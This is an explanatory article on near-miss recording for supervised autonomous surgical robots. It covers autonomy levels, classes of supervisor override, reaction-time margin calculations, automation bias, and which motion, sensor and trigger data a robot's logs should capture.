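# Near-Miss Records for AI-Assisted Medical Robots: What to Log When a Supervisor Overrides the Machine, and How the Records Are Used

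## Medical robots that act under supervision, and what counts as a close call

A surgical robot uses a computer-controlled mechanism to hold, position or move a surgical instrument. Surgeons control most of these robots directly, motion by motion. A smaller group can perform part of an operation on their own, such as keeping a camera on the right spot or cutting bone to a plan, while a clinician, called the supervisor, watches and stays ready to take over. A near-miss record covers an event in which the supervisor takes over, the patient is unharmed and the operation continues. It describes what the robot was doing, what the supervisor did and why. Hospitals, manufacturers and regulators can use these records to find a hazard before it injures someone.

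### Robots that the surgeon drives and robots that carry out a step

The da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical, is the standard example of a teleoperated robot. The surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the instruments inside the patient follow. Software in such a robot may filter out a tremor, but the surgeon's hands drive every motion. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the da Vinci with the TSolution One, an orthopedic robot from Think Surgical. The TSolution One's planning software designs a hip or knee procedure to fit the patient's anatomy. After the surgeon approves the plan, the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.

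A bone-milling robot has an intended path, which its software planned in advance, and a supervisor can object to that path even when the robot follows it perfectly. Such disagreements between a person and a working machine are a large part of what a near-miss record has to capture. They hardly arise in teleoperation, where an instrument heads the wrong way either because the surgeon's hand sent it there or because the machine failed to follow the hand.

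The Maestro, from the Paris company Moon Surgical, falls between the two. It is a cart with two motorized arms that stands beside the table during keyhole surgery in the abdomen. One arm holds the laparoscope, the camera tube that shows the inside of the body. The other can hold an instrument, for instance to pull tissue out of the way. The surgeon stays at the patient's side, takes an instrument by its handle and moves it freely while the motors carry its weight. When the surgeon lets go, the arm holds the instrument in place. In the functions described so far, the robot doesn't start any movement by itself.

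That changed with an optional function called ScoPilot, the subject of the FDA's clearance of March 2025 (the FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides which medical devices may go on sale in the United States). ScoPilot makes the camera follow an instrument:

1. The laparoscope's video goes to image-processing software, which continuously locates the surgical tools in the picture.
2. The surgeon switches the function on and chooses a tool to follow.
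3. The software works out how the picture shifts as the laparoscope moves, and generates a trajectory for the arm.
4. The arm moves the camera so that the chosen tool stays in the middle of the view.

Moon Surgical trained the tool-finding model on recordings of real operations, and the model does not keep learning in the operating room. The robot checks its speed, acceleration, motor current and torque against set limits, and brakes lock the arms if it detects a fault. The surgeon can also adjust or override the camera at any moment (Azagury, Leclerc and colleagues, 2026, *Laparoscopic Roux-en-Y Gastric Bypass with the Maestro™ System*).

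Much of the field began with robots that move a camera, and a good deal of the research is still about them. The first surgical robot that the FDA cleared, in 1993, was an endoscope positioner called AESOP. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, and about 70% of the studies concerned camera guidance. The researchers evaluated the robots using physical models, simulations or animal tissue, not patients.

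### Levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy describes how the deciding and acting are divided between the robot and the clinician. Lee and colleagues drew on earlier proposals and draft standards to build a scale from 0 to 5, then applied it to the surgical robots the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 distinct robots. None are at level 0, because that level means surgery without a robot.

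| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots, 2015–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Steadies, guides or constrains the surgeon's motions | Controls every motion directly and continuously | 42 (86%) |
| 2, task autonomy | Executes a preprogrammed action for one specific task | Selects the task and supplies the information it needs | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient, then executes the approved one | Chooses or revises the plan, then supervises | 3 (6%) |
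| 4, high-level autonomy | Selects the best plan itself, executes it and makes minor changes on the way | Approves the plan and supervises | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Decides on and performs the whole procedure | May step in, but the robot does not need it | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 were a prostate biopsy robot, a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants, and the TSolution One. Level 2 included the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet after the surgeon completes a treatment map, and the Senhance, which has automated camera control.

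These figures are now out of date. The FDA authorized the first Versius, a soft-tissue robot from the British company CMR Surgical, in October 2024, and cleared its successor, Versius Plus, and Medtronic's Hugo in December 2025, according to MedTech Dive. Medtronic then won clearance for a spine surgery system (The Robot Report, *Medtronic earns FDA clearance for Stealth AXiS spinal surgery system*, 2026). The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's Ottava in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Johnson & Johnson's robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*, 2026). Versius, Hugo and Ottava are console robots, so they mostly add to Level 1.

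The FDA has now authorized more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a RAPS article on the agency's meeting of December 2 and 3, 2026. Subtracting 49 from that total would not give the number of new robots, because Lee and colleagues counted all generations of a robot as one and the FDA may count differently. The FDA's decisions also aren't enough to work out the new share of robots at each level of autonomy. The Maestro's clearance, for example, doesn't give a level. ScoPilot looks like Level 2 under Lee and colleagues' definitions, since it performs one preset task when the surgeon selects it.

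Even existing grades are open to dispute. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts supervised bone milling at Level 4, while Lee and colleagues put it at Level 3. The difference seems to arise because *Surgery 4.0* stresses that the robot, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the bone, while Lee and colleagues separate the two levels by who selects the plan. Lee and colleagues also grade each robot by its most autonomous function, so a Maestro would keep its grade even with ScoPilot switched off and the surgeon positioning the camera by hand. A near-miss record should therefore name the function that was running at the time, not just the robot's level. Lee and colleagues also warn that the level is not a full measure of risk, which depends on the procedure.

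The FDA's vocabulary has shifted too. From 2015 the agency preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that every system it had cleared needed the surgeon's direct and continuous control and so had no autonomy. In August 2026 an FDA official used the Maestro as an example of software "autonomously moving the camera" (Agler, 2026, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*). By then the robot's legal category had also changed. In its June 2024 clearance, before ScoPilot, the Maestro was an operating-table accessory in Class I (lowest risk). With ScoPilot it became an endoscope accessory in Class II (moderate risk).

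### Near miss, adverse event, malfunction, override

A near miss, or close call, is an event that could have harmed a patient but did not, whether by chance or because someone or something stopped it. An adverse event is one in which a patient was harmed in connection with care or a device. The terms differ by whether the patient was harmed, so a single event cannot be both.

A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended, whether or not it causes harm. An override is a supervisor's action that stops, changes or replaces what the robot is doing or is about to do. Either can happen without the other, and a near miss can involve one, both or neither. Four invented cases, in which nobody is hurt, show these combinations.

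- Malfunction, no override: a position sensor in a camera arm fails while the arm is moving toward the liver. A second sensor disagrees with it, the robot registers a fault and the brakes lock. The surgeon learns of the problem from a warning light.
- Override, no malfunction: a robot is milling a knee exactly to the approved plan when a retractor slips and a ligament slides into the cutter's way. The surgeon sees it and presses stop.
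- Both: the surgeon switches camera following off, but the arm keeps moving and pushes the laparoscope toward the bowel. The surgeon hits the emergency stop.
- Neither: the camera follows the chosen instrument just as it should, and a second instrument drops out of the picture. Its tip presses on the bowel for a minute. No one notices until a colleague watches the video the next day.

A hospital that opened a file only when a supervisor took over would have no record of the failed sensor or the unseen instrument. A hospital that opened one only after a malfunction would also miss the unseen instrument, which was discovered only on the video, as well as the ligament case, arguably the closest of the four to a serious injury. The hazard of an unseen instrument is familiar enough that Agler's slides also feature a software product that marks on the screen where an instrument left the view.

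Real events are harder to sort. Suppose ScoPilot loses the tool it is following and the camera drifts. Moon Surgical tested the model against thresholds for average precision and average recall, which measure what share of its detections are correct and what share of the tools in view it finds. A model can meet these thresholds and still get individual frames wrong, so one mistake does not put the robot outside its specification. But the robot did fail to perform as intended at that moment, which the second half of the definition covers. Whoever sorts the records needs to decide in advance whether camera drift counts as a malfunction or normal behavior, or hospitals will classify it differently.

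Many overrides are not close calls. A surgeon may move the camera only because she prefers a wider view. Colan and colleagues found that matching a robot's behavior to the surgeon's preferences was a challenge in 20 of their 32 studies, especially in camera guidance. An override is a good reason to ask what happened, but it does not establish that the patient was in danger.

A fault can still cause an injury even when a supervisor is able to override the machine. Agler's list of risks for autonomous devices begins with the possibility that the machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. The list also warns that clinicians may defer to a machine that is wrong, and that people who handle a device less may lose track of what it is doing. In all these situations, a second or two of attention could determine whether the same fault ends as a close call or an adverse event.

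### Why record an event that hurt no one

The slipped retractor is the simplest example of why close calls are worth recording. If the surgeon had glanced away, the cutter would have gone through the ligament and the hospital would have had an adverse event to investigate. The investigators would have found that the retractor could slip and that the robot could not detect it. A record of the surgeon pressing stop exposes the same hazard, without a patient being harmed.

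Close calls may also be more frequent than injuries, which are too rare to learn much from in a small series. Azagury and colleagues compared 54 gastric bypass operations with the Maestro to 54 matched operations without it, and found no device-related complications. That is reassuring only up to a point, because a robot that caused complications in 5.4% of operations would still have about a one in twenty chance of causing none in 54. The study reported complications, readmissions, returns to the operating room and device-related adverse events, but not how often the surgeons overrode the camera or why. There may have been no overrides, but any that did occur would have pointed to problems that the complication count could not reveal.

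Of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review, only 19 came with clinical testing data, including all three at Level 3. For the other 30, many awkward situations will first turn up in ordinary use, after the robots are sold.

After a close call, the people who saw it are also free to describe it the same day, if someone asks. The surgeon who stopped the cutter can say what she saw and what she expected to happen next, and the nurse may remember when the retractor was last adjusted. After an injury, the team has to treat the patient first, and by the time anyone asks them about it, the outcome may have distorted their memories of the seconds before it. They are probably also more guarded because they fear blame.

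A close call shows that a hazard exists, but not how often it will hurt someone. Fifty overrides of a drifting camera might have prevented no injuries, because surgeons tend to stop cutting when they cannot see, while a single override of a bone cutter may have saved a ligament. The number of records also depends on who is supervising. With the same robot and the same fault, a surgeon who takes over late may have fewer close calls and more injuries than one who takes over early.

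## How a supervisor takes control, and why the reason matters

Whether a supervisor takes over in time depends on how fast the robot is moving and how far it is from anything it shouldn't touch. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to work this out for one research robot, which cuts tumors out of kidneys by itself while a person supervises. The operation, a partial nephrectomy, is meant to remove the tumor and a layer of healthy tissue around it, called the margin, while keeping the rest of the kidney. So far the robot has operated only on hydrogel models, which are cast from patients' CT scans and do not bleed.

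The robot aims for a margin of 6 mm around the tumor. A cut that strays into the tumor can leave cancer cells behind or spread them, and often nobody knows until a pathologist examines the specimen hours or days later. The supervisor therefore has to object before or during the cut.

### The steps of an override

1. The robot shows or begins a motion. Before each cut, a depth camera captures the surface of the kidney, a neural network infers where the tumor lies underneath, and the software draws the planned cut on a screen.
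2. The supervisor notices that something is wrong, either on the screen or in the tissue.
3. The supervisor decides whether to step in.
4. The supervisor acts, for example by rejecting the plan or halting the arms.
5. The robot stops, if it was moving.
6. A person resumes control, or fixes the problem and lets the robot continue.

Kilmer and colleagues built their robot with four interlocks, which are safeguards that block or limit dangerous motion. The interlocks work at different points in this sequence.

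- **Plan approval.** The cutting arm does not move until the supervisor approves the plan. A rejection sends the robot back to capture the kidney again. The researchers consider this the main protection against an unintended cut.
- **Speed limits.** The tools move at no more than 2 mm/s while cutting or inside tissue, 5 mm/s close to tissue without touching it, and 60 mm/s in free space.
- **Software halt.** The supervisor can shut down the program that drives the arms. A watchdog in the arms' own controllers then applies a controlled stop within 2 milliseconds for the cutting arm and 8 for the gripping arm.
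- **Hardware cutoffs.** An assistant can block all outside commands to the arms, which then hold their position. The assistant also has charge of the cutting tool's power cable and can unplug it.

The last item is there because the tool cuts with an electric current, and the unit that supplies it is not programmable. The software halt therefore stops the arms but not the current, so a stationary needle could go on burning the tissue it touches until someone cuts the power.

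In eight operations, the supervisor never used the emergency halt but rejected 20 plans. The robot made 77 cuts, so the supervisor rejected about one plan in five. These rejections count as overrides because they changed what the robot was about to do, even though the arm had not moved. The supervisor rejected a plan when the network's picture of the kidney differed substantially from what the supervisor could see. This usually happened because the software had failed to separate the kidney cleanly from the background.

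Such errors can be large. In a separate test, the researchers skipped a step that trims stray points from the edge of the kidney image, and the average error in locating the tumor's center rose from 2.1 mm to 13.2 mm, more than twice the width of the margin. A supervisor who approved a plan with an error that large could have sent the needle through the tumor.

### How much margin an override leaves

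At 2 mm/s, the needle crosses a 6 mm margin in 3 seconds, which Kilmer and colleagues describe as the supervisor's response window. This window applies when the needle has turned directly toward the tumor, since a normal cut runs alongside it. The 3 seconds start when the needle turns, whether or not anyone has noticed, and the needle keeps advancing until the arm stops.

The distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the time that passes. That time has three parts: the supervisor has to notice the problem, act on it, and wait for the robot to stop. Subtracting the distance from the original margin gives what is left:

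**margin left = margin − speed × (noticing time + acting time + stopping time)**

Noticing time here includes the time spent deciding, because an observer can rarely tell when the supervisor stops noticing and starts deciding. The formula is slightly pessimistic because it assumes the needle moves at full speed until it stops.

Suppose the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice and decide and 0.5 seconds to reach the control, and the arm takes 0.2 seconds to stop. These times are invented. In those 2.2 seconds, a needle moving at 2 mm/s travels 4.4 mm, leaving 1.6 mm of the margin. At 5 mm/s, it would cross the whole 6 mm margin in 1.2 seconds, before the supervisor had decided to act, and would stop 5 mm past the edge of the tumor. With these reaction times, the highest speed that would keep the needle out of the tumor is about 2.7 mm/s.

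The formula also shows where an improvement would help most. At 2 mm/s, a brake that worked in half the time would save 0.2 mm, while a display that helped the supervisor notice the problem half a second sooner would save 1 mm.

Automatic monitoring could help too, but some monitors are too slow. In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid robot that fetches supplies and hands them to a surgeon in a simulated operating room. Its force sensing triggered a protective response in about 20 milliseconds on average, while a vision-language model, which interprets camera images, took 4.8 seconds. The two responded to different hazards, so their times aren't directly comparable, but a needle moving at 2 mm/s would travel almost 10 mm in 4.8 seconds. Force sensing is fast enough, but it would be of little use here if the needle met no unusual resistance on entering the tumor.

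The margin is also uncertain. Kilmer and colleagues scanned the eight specimens afterward and found an average margin of 2.17 mm at the thinnest point, although the robot had aimed for 6 mm everywhere. A needle that turned toward the tumor at such a point would have reached it in about 1.1 seconds. A surgeon who operated on four of the models by hand left even less, an average of 0.57 mm at the thinnest point, without cutting into a tumor. But the surgeon was holding the scissors and did not have to notice and interrupt a robot's mistake.

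### Stopping the robot and taking over

After the robot stops, a person has to take over and finish the task. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) measured how long this handover takes in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*. They studied an industrial robot, not a medical one, that tightens bolts on pipe joints while the operator works from a distance. To take over, the operator stops the robot and then engages a haptic device, a hand-held stylus that lets the operator steer the arm and feel the forces on it. The stylus can engage only when it is at the same angle as the robot's tool.

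In 20 trials, one experienced operator who had trained on the device took 3 to 10 seconds to go from stopping the robot to effective manual control. A newcomer might well need longer. In one trial, the arm collided with itself after the operator took over, and the operator did not notice. Someone who has just taken over may be concentrating on the tool and lose track of the rest of the machine.

The 3 to 10 second delay matters when leaving the tool stationary is itself dangerous, for example when a vessel is bleeding or the patient's breathing is pushing tissue against the instrument. It does not belong in the margin formula, because a stationary tool uses up no more margin. The delay probably varies a good deal between medical robots. A surgeon at the table who can grasp the instrument's handle should be quicker than one who has to walk to a console.

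The robot may also regain control. In Kilmer and colleagues' experiments, the vacuum gripper failed to hold the tumor three times, all on models of the same patient's kidney. Someone reattached it by hand and the robot continued. Jia and colleagues' humanoid has two rules for resuming. After it backs away from a person during a handover, it can continue once the software classifies the situation as safe. After an emergency stop, it stays still until it receives an explicit recovery signal from outside. The second rule seems better suited to a close call because it gives people a chance to see what happened before the robot moves again.

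### Different reasons for the same action

A surgeon may press stop to save a ligament or to clean the camera, and the machine receives the same command either way. People therefore have to sort overrides by reason to learn from them. Five classes cover the overrides that happen, and a sixth covers cases where the supervisor should have overridden the machine but did not.

| Class | What distinguishes it | Example |
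|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The robot would probably have harmed the patient otherwise | A ligament slips into the path of a bone cutter, and the surgeon stops it in time |
| Precautionary | The supervisor had good reason for doubt, but harm was uncertain | A planned cut looks deeper than expected, and the surgeon asks for a new plan |
| Mistaken | The supervisor misjudged a safe motion, or the takeover created a danger of its own | The surgeon misreads the screen and pulls a well-placed camera toward the bowel |
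| Routine | The supervisor had a preference or a practical need and suspected no danger | The surgeon wants a wider view, or stops to clean the lens |
| Late | The supervisor was right to step in, but the margin had already gone | The surgeon stops the cutter after it has entered the area she meant to protect |
| Missed | The situation called for an override, and nobody stepped in | The camera follows one instrument while another presses on the bowel out of view |

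A necessary override that succeeds is a near miss. Late and missed overrides can also be near misses, if the patient escapes harm by luck, or they can be adverse events. A mistaken override may turn a harmless situation into a near miss.

The reason for an override also affects what someone should do about it. If surgeons keep overriding a camera because they like a wider view, the manufacturer could add a setting, but if they do it because the camera drifts toward the bowel, the robot has a fault. Counting both together could make a merely annoying robot look dangerous. The supervisor often cannot tell at the time which class applies, so a reviewer may have to decide later by working out what the robot would have done without the override.

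Each of the 20 plan rejections in Kilmer and colleagues' paper was necessary or precautionary, depending on how bad the plan was. The paper also appears to include missed overrides. For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler method on four models. It captured the kidney only once, at the start, and assumed that the tumor would keep its shape as the gripper pulled on it. In one operation, the supervisor hit the emergency halt because the cutting needle had come too close to the vacuum pad, though the two did not collide. In the other three, the robot punctured the tumor and nobody halted it.

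Blaming the supervisor for all three punctures would be unfair. Tissue hides the tumor during the deeper cuts, and with only one capture the supervisor could not ask for a plan based on a fresh view. Researchers who want to compare two methods also have a reason to let the worse one run. But a hospital that recorded only emergency halts would have a single entry from these four operations, for the one in which the robot did not puncture the tumor.

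Routine interruptions create the opposite problem, because they can fill a log with events unrelated to danger. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports gallbladder removals in two live pigs using a humanoid robot. A surgeon drove the robot from a console, so the pauses in these operations were not overrides of an autonomous function, but they give an idea of how often robotic surgery stops for ordinary reasons.

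| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Minor pauses (under 1 minute) | 7 | 4 |
| Major pauses (over 3 minutes) | 2 | 3 |
| Times the team recalibrated or repositioned the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Time the surgeon was actively driving the robot | 56 min 15 s | 31 min 59 s |

Eleven of the 16 pauses were minor ones to clean the camera or adjust an instrument. Liang and colleagues regard these as a normal part of keyhole surgery, with or without a robot.

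The major pauses are harder to classify. Some were for exchanging instruments, which is routine. Others were for recalibrating the robot when its estimate of where the instruments entered the body had drifted too far, which is at least precautionary. Both kinds could last more than three minutes, so a hospital couldn't sort them by length alone. In the first operation, the team recalibrated or repositioned the robot eight times, but only two pauses qualified as major.

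The second operation had fewer pauses in total, but it had a minor bile spill and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. Ranking the two operations by fewest pauses would therefore have put the less smooth one first. Two animals are too few to show how pauses relate to complications.

### How experience changes the decision to step in

People watching the same robot step in at different moments. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, using a simulated tracked vehicle that explores tunnels, again not a medical robot. The 27 participants were 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of AI and robotics, and 5 with substantial experience.

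All participants watched the same four recorded runs, each with a failure that the researchers had planned. In three runs the robot got stuck, and in the other it skipped an unexplored tunnel. Participants could step in once per run by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from that moment and compared how much of the tunnel the robot explored with how much it explored when left alone.

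Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the intermediate and experienced groups. They tended to react to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, while experienced participants gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Help from the two groups that waited longer led the robot to explore significantly more than it did alone, but help from novices did not. In the run with the unexplored tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help, because its mistake came near the end and only a few participants recognized it.

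Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had helped. Among the 19 who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. A supervisor's confidence that an override was necessary is therefore weak evidence that it was necessary.

The finding most likely to carry over to hospitals is that newcomers and experts will override the same robot differently, and that some of the newcomers' overrides will be unnecessary. The results don't justify telling surgeons to wait longer. A robot stuck in a tunnel loses time, but a needle heading for a tumor at 2 mm/s loses 2 mm of margin every second the surgeon waits. The experienced group was also very small, and real supervisors can step in more than once.

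Most participants, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. That would be convenient when the robot can detect its own difficulty, but a supervisor who has learned to wait for a request may not step in when the robot can't detect it.

### Why a supervisor may fail to step in

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system does not flag. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* also counts failing to act because no alert came as automation bias, and argues that time pressure makes the risk worse in surgery.

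A supervisor who loses situational awareness no longer has an accurate idea of what the robot or the patient is doing. This differs from automation bias because the surgeon may not see a bad cut at all, whereas a surgeon with automation bias may see it and assume the software is right. Either failure lengthens the noticing time in the margin formula, and in the worst case the supervisor never overrides the robot.

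Agler's August 2026 list of risks for the FDA includes both, along with the opposite problem, automation rejection, in which users distrust a device and refuse actions that would have helped. Rejection would show up as mistaken overrides, and automation bias as failures to override when needed. Few overrides could therefore mean that the robot is working well or that its supervisors have stopped questioning it. Agler's suggested remedies include human factors testing, which examines how people use a device in practice.

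The clearest measurements of automation bias in medicine come from studies of people reading images. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports on a study with a test set of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On such cases, radiologists working without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) than radiologists working with it.

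The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

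A supervisor of Kilmer and colleagues' robot could be in a similar position. The robot made between 8 and 11 cuts per operation, so by the last one the supervisor had usually watched at least seven go well.

The effect is sometimes weaker. In an experiment with X-ray images, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. These studies also do not establish how strong the bias is in someone supervising a moving robot. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that even for live ultrasound scanning, no comparable experiment has given operators deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Unlike a radiologist, who can look at a mammogram again, a surgeon watching a cut has only a few seconds, though she may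 also see the tissue react in a way that warns her.

The effort an override takes could also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI more favorably.

Rejecting a surgical robot's plan takes time. Kilmer and colleagues' robot operated twice on models of the same patient's kidney. The operation took just under 10 minutes with one rejected plan and almost 18 with eight, although gripper failures on that patient's models may explain some of the difference. In a real partial nephrectomy, surgeons commonly clamp the kidney's blood supply before they cut. A supervisor who knows the kidney is without blood has a strong incentive to approve a doubtful plan.

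## What the robot should record by itself

Kilmer and colleagues published a short monitoring log with their results. It counts the rejected plans, the gripper failures and the one emergency halt, and it lists no collisions or unintended activations of the cutting current. These totals help compare the robot's main method with the simpler one, but nobody could tell from them whether a particular rejection was necessary or merely precautionary. Judging that requires the rejected plan, the kidney image it was based on and the time of each step. The supervisor can't write all that down during an operation, so the robot has to save it.

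### Where the instrument was going

A log of a robot's movement can include the intended path, which the software planned; the commanded motion, which the controller sent to the motors as instructions; and the actual motion, which the joint sensors measured. A log of only the actual motion is of limited use in a review.

Suppose a surgeon stops a bone cutter 4 mm from a ligament. If the software planned to turn the cutter away after another millimeter, the ligament was probably safe and the override was mistaken or precautionary. If the planned path continued through the ligament, the override was necessary. The cutter's actual motion is the same in both cases, so a reviewer needs the planned path to tell them apart.

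A rejected plan leaves even less evidence, because the cut never starts. On Kilmer and colleagues' robot, a log of actual motion after a rejection would show the arm waiting, then going back to photograph the kidney again.

Reviewers often can't reconstruct the robot's intended path later. Kilmer and colleagues' robot computes a new plan from a fresh image before every cut, so a rejected plan is lost unless the software saves it. A bone-milling plan is easier to keep because the surgeon approves it before cutting begins. ScoPilot's camera following is harder to log because the system generates its trajectory as it goes, so there is no complete plan to save. The log needs to show which tool the software was following and the position it was steering toward at each moment.

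The robot should save its whole planned path, including the part beyond where it stopped, in the same coordinates as the anatomy. Kilmer and colleagues placed a checkerboard near the kidney model and calibrated the camera and both arms to it, so that the planned cut and the tumor shared one coordinate system. Without that calibration, the distance between the path and the tumor would be unknown.

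Comparing the three kinds of motion also helps engineers locate a fault. If the intended path ran into the ligament, they should start with the planning software or the images it used. If the path was good but the commands departed from it, the trouble lies between the planner and the controller, unless a speed limit explains the difference. If the arm didn't follow its commands, a motor or brake may have failed, or something may have blocked it.

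### The other machine data

Reviewers need seven other groups of data alongside the motion.

| Data | Question it answers | What nobody can know without it |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronized time | In what order did things happen, and how far apart? | Whether the surgeon pressed stop before or after the robot braked on its own |
| Control mode and who held control | Was the robot or a person moving the instrument? | Whether the event was an override at all |
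| Forces and energy delivery | How hard did the tool press, and was it cutting or burning? | Whether a stationary tool was still injuring tissue |
| Video and other sensor input | What could the robot and the supervisor see? | Whether the hazard was in view |
| The model's version, settings, output and confidence | What did the software take the scene to be? | Whether the error began in recognizing the anatomy or in planning the motion |
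| Alarms and interlock states | What had the robot detected, and which safeguards were on? | Whether the supervisor had a warning |
| Override signal and time to standstill | When did the command arrive, and how long did the robot keep moving? | How much of the margin the braking used up |

The robot needs to log at least two entries for each transfer of control. A draft ISO/IEC standard on logging for AI systems (2025) splits a transfer into one controller releasing the controls and another taking them over. In Pagliara and colleagues' bolting trials, several seconds passed between these two steps, and a single "manual mode" entry would hide that nobody was steering during that time.

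The override signal may also bypass the program that keeps the log. Kilmer and colleagues' emergency halt works below the software that plans the operation. This is safer because the halt doesn't have to wait for the planner to reach a convenient point. But if only the planner writes the log, it could show a cut in progress and no stop. The arms' controllers should therefore log when the signal arrived and when the arm last moved. The interval between the two is the stopping time in the margin formula. The robot can't measure how long the surgeon took to notice the problem, but a camera in the room could at least record when her hand started toward the button.

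The cutting current is easy to miss for a similar reason, because the software on Kilmer and colleagues' robot doesn't control it. If the arms halted but the needle kept burning for three seconds, the motion data would show only that the arms had stopped. A current sensor on the cable would detect that the current was still on.

Recording the model's confidence separates two failures that look alike on video. For example, when the camera follows the wrong instrument, the software may have been only 55% confident in its identification. It could then have stopped or asked for help, and the manufacturer should review the confidence threshold for doing so. If the software was 99% confident, no sensible threshold would have helped, and the model itself needs improvement.

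### Continuous logs, rolling buffers and triggers

A continuous log saves everything from the start of the operation to the end. In the invented case of the unseen instrument, only this method would reliably keep the video of the tip pressing on the bowel, because neither the robot nor the staff knew at the time that anything was wrong. But it takes the most storage and holds the most private material, and someone still has to find the right minute in a recording that may last for hours.

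A rolling buffer holds only the most recent data, say the last ten minutes, and overwrites the oldest data as new data arrive. When a chosen event, called a trigger, occurs, the recorder saves the buffer and keeps recording for a set time afterward. Data are lost if no trigger occurs before they are overwritten.

The buffer has to reach back far enough to capture the plan the supervisor approved. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a 2026 proposal for self-driving vehicles that would require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. That would be too short for a robot like Kilmer and colleagues', which made one cut about every 75 seconds, including imaging, planning and approval. Seven seconds of data before an emergency halt would often begin after the supervisor had approved the plan. The buffer must either be longer or include the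 current plan, however old it is.

Several triggers need no report from a person:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The most urgent takeovers | Rejected plans, and a surgeon who pushes the camera aside by hand |
| Mode change | Quiet handovers as well as urgent ones | Corrections that leave the robot in the same mode |
| Force limit | Collisions and tissue under strain | A sharp needle entering soft tissue, or contact with a part that has no sensor |
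| Boundary limit | A tool crossing a line around protected anatomy | Anatomy that has moved, or that the software has put in the wrong place |

In Kilmer and colleagues' tests of the simpler method, the last weakness might well have caused a boundary trigger to miss the three punctures. The software had the wrong shape for the tumor, so it would have measured the needle's distance from the wrong surface.

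Triggers can also be too sensitive. OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash, and too sensitive a trigger if the recorder has to store data over several months. Their members would have to build the recorders, so they have an interest in fewer triggers, but hospitals would have the same problem. A mode-change trigger could save a file every time the surgeon takes over the camera to clean the lens, and enough of those files could push an important one out of memory.

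Two more triggers would be easy to add: the rejection of a plan, and a stop command after which the robot does not come to a standstill within the expected time. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard on AI logging, explicitly counts the absence of an expected change as an event.

The methods work best together. A recorder can keep a sparse log of the whole operation, with every mode change, every alarm and perhaps one position reading a second. It can also save full-rate data and video around each trigger. If somebody raises a concern the next day about an event that set off no trigger, reviewers at least have a timeline from the sparse log.

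### How much storage a recording takes

Storage needs follow from the number of channels, the size of each value and the sampling rate. For a robot with 100 channels of 8 bytes each, sampled 1,000 times a second:

**100 × 8 bytes × 1,000 per second × 3,600 seconds = 2.88 GB an hour**

Video at 20 megabits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second, adds:

**2.5 MB per second × 3,600 seconds = 9 GB an hour**

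Together they come to about 11.9 GB an hour before any compression of the machine data. A robot that does 500 two-hour operations a year would fill about 12 terabytes, not counting backups. The rate of 1,000 samples a second is also higher than necessary. Kilmer and colleagues control one arm at 500 updates a second and the other at 125, so sampling those commands faster would mostly store duplicates.

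Video makes up three quarters of the data. The machine data from all 500 operations would take up only 2.9 terabytes, and the hospital could add 10 minutes of video, or 1.5 GB, for each saved event.

The commanded positions of a six-jointed arm need only six of the 100 channels, or about 0.17 GB an hour, which is 1.5% of the combined total. An intended path that the software computes once per cut would normally take far less, so saving space is a poor reason to record only where the arm went.

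### What existing recorders capture

When something goes wrong in surgery, people usually have to reconstruct it from memory and notes, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. Surgical robots can already precisely record the surgeon's hand movements and the resulting instrument paths, which a reviewer could watch alongside the video.

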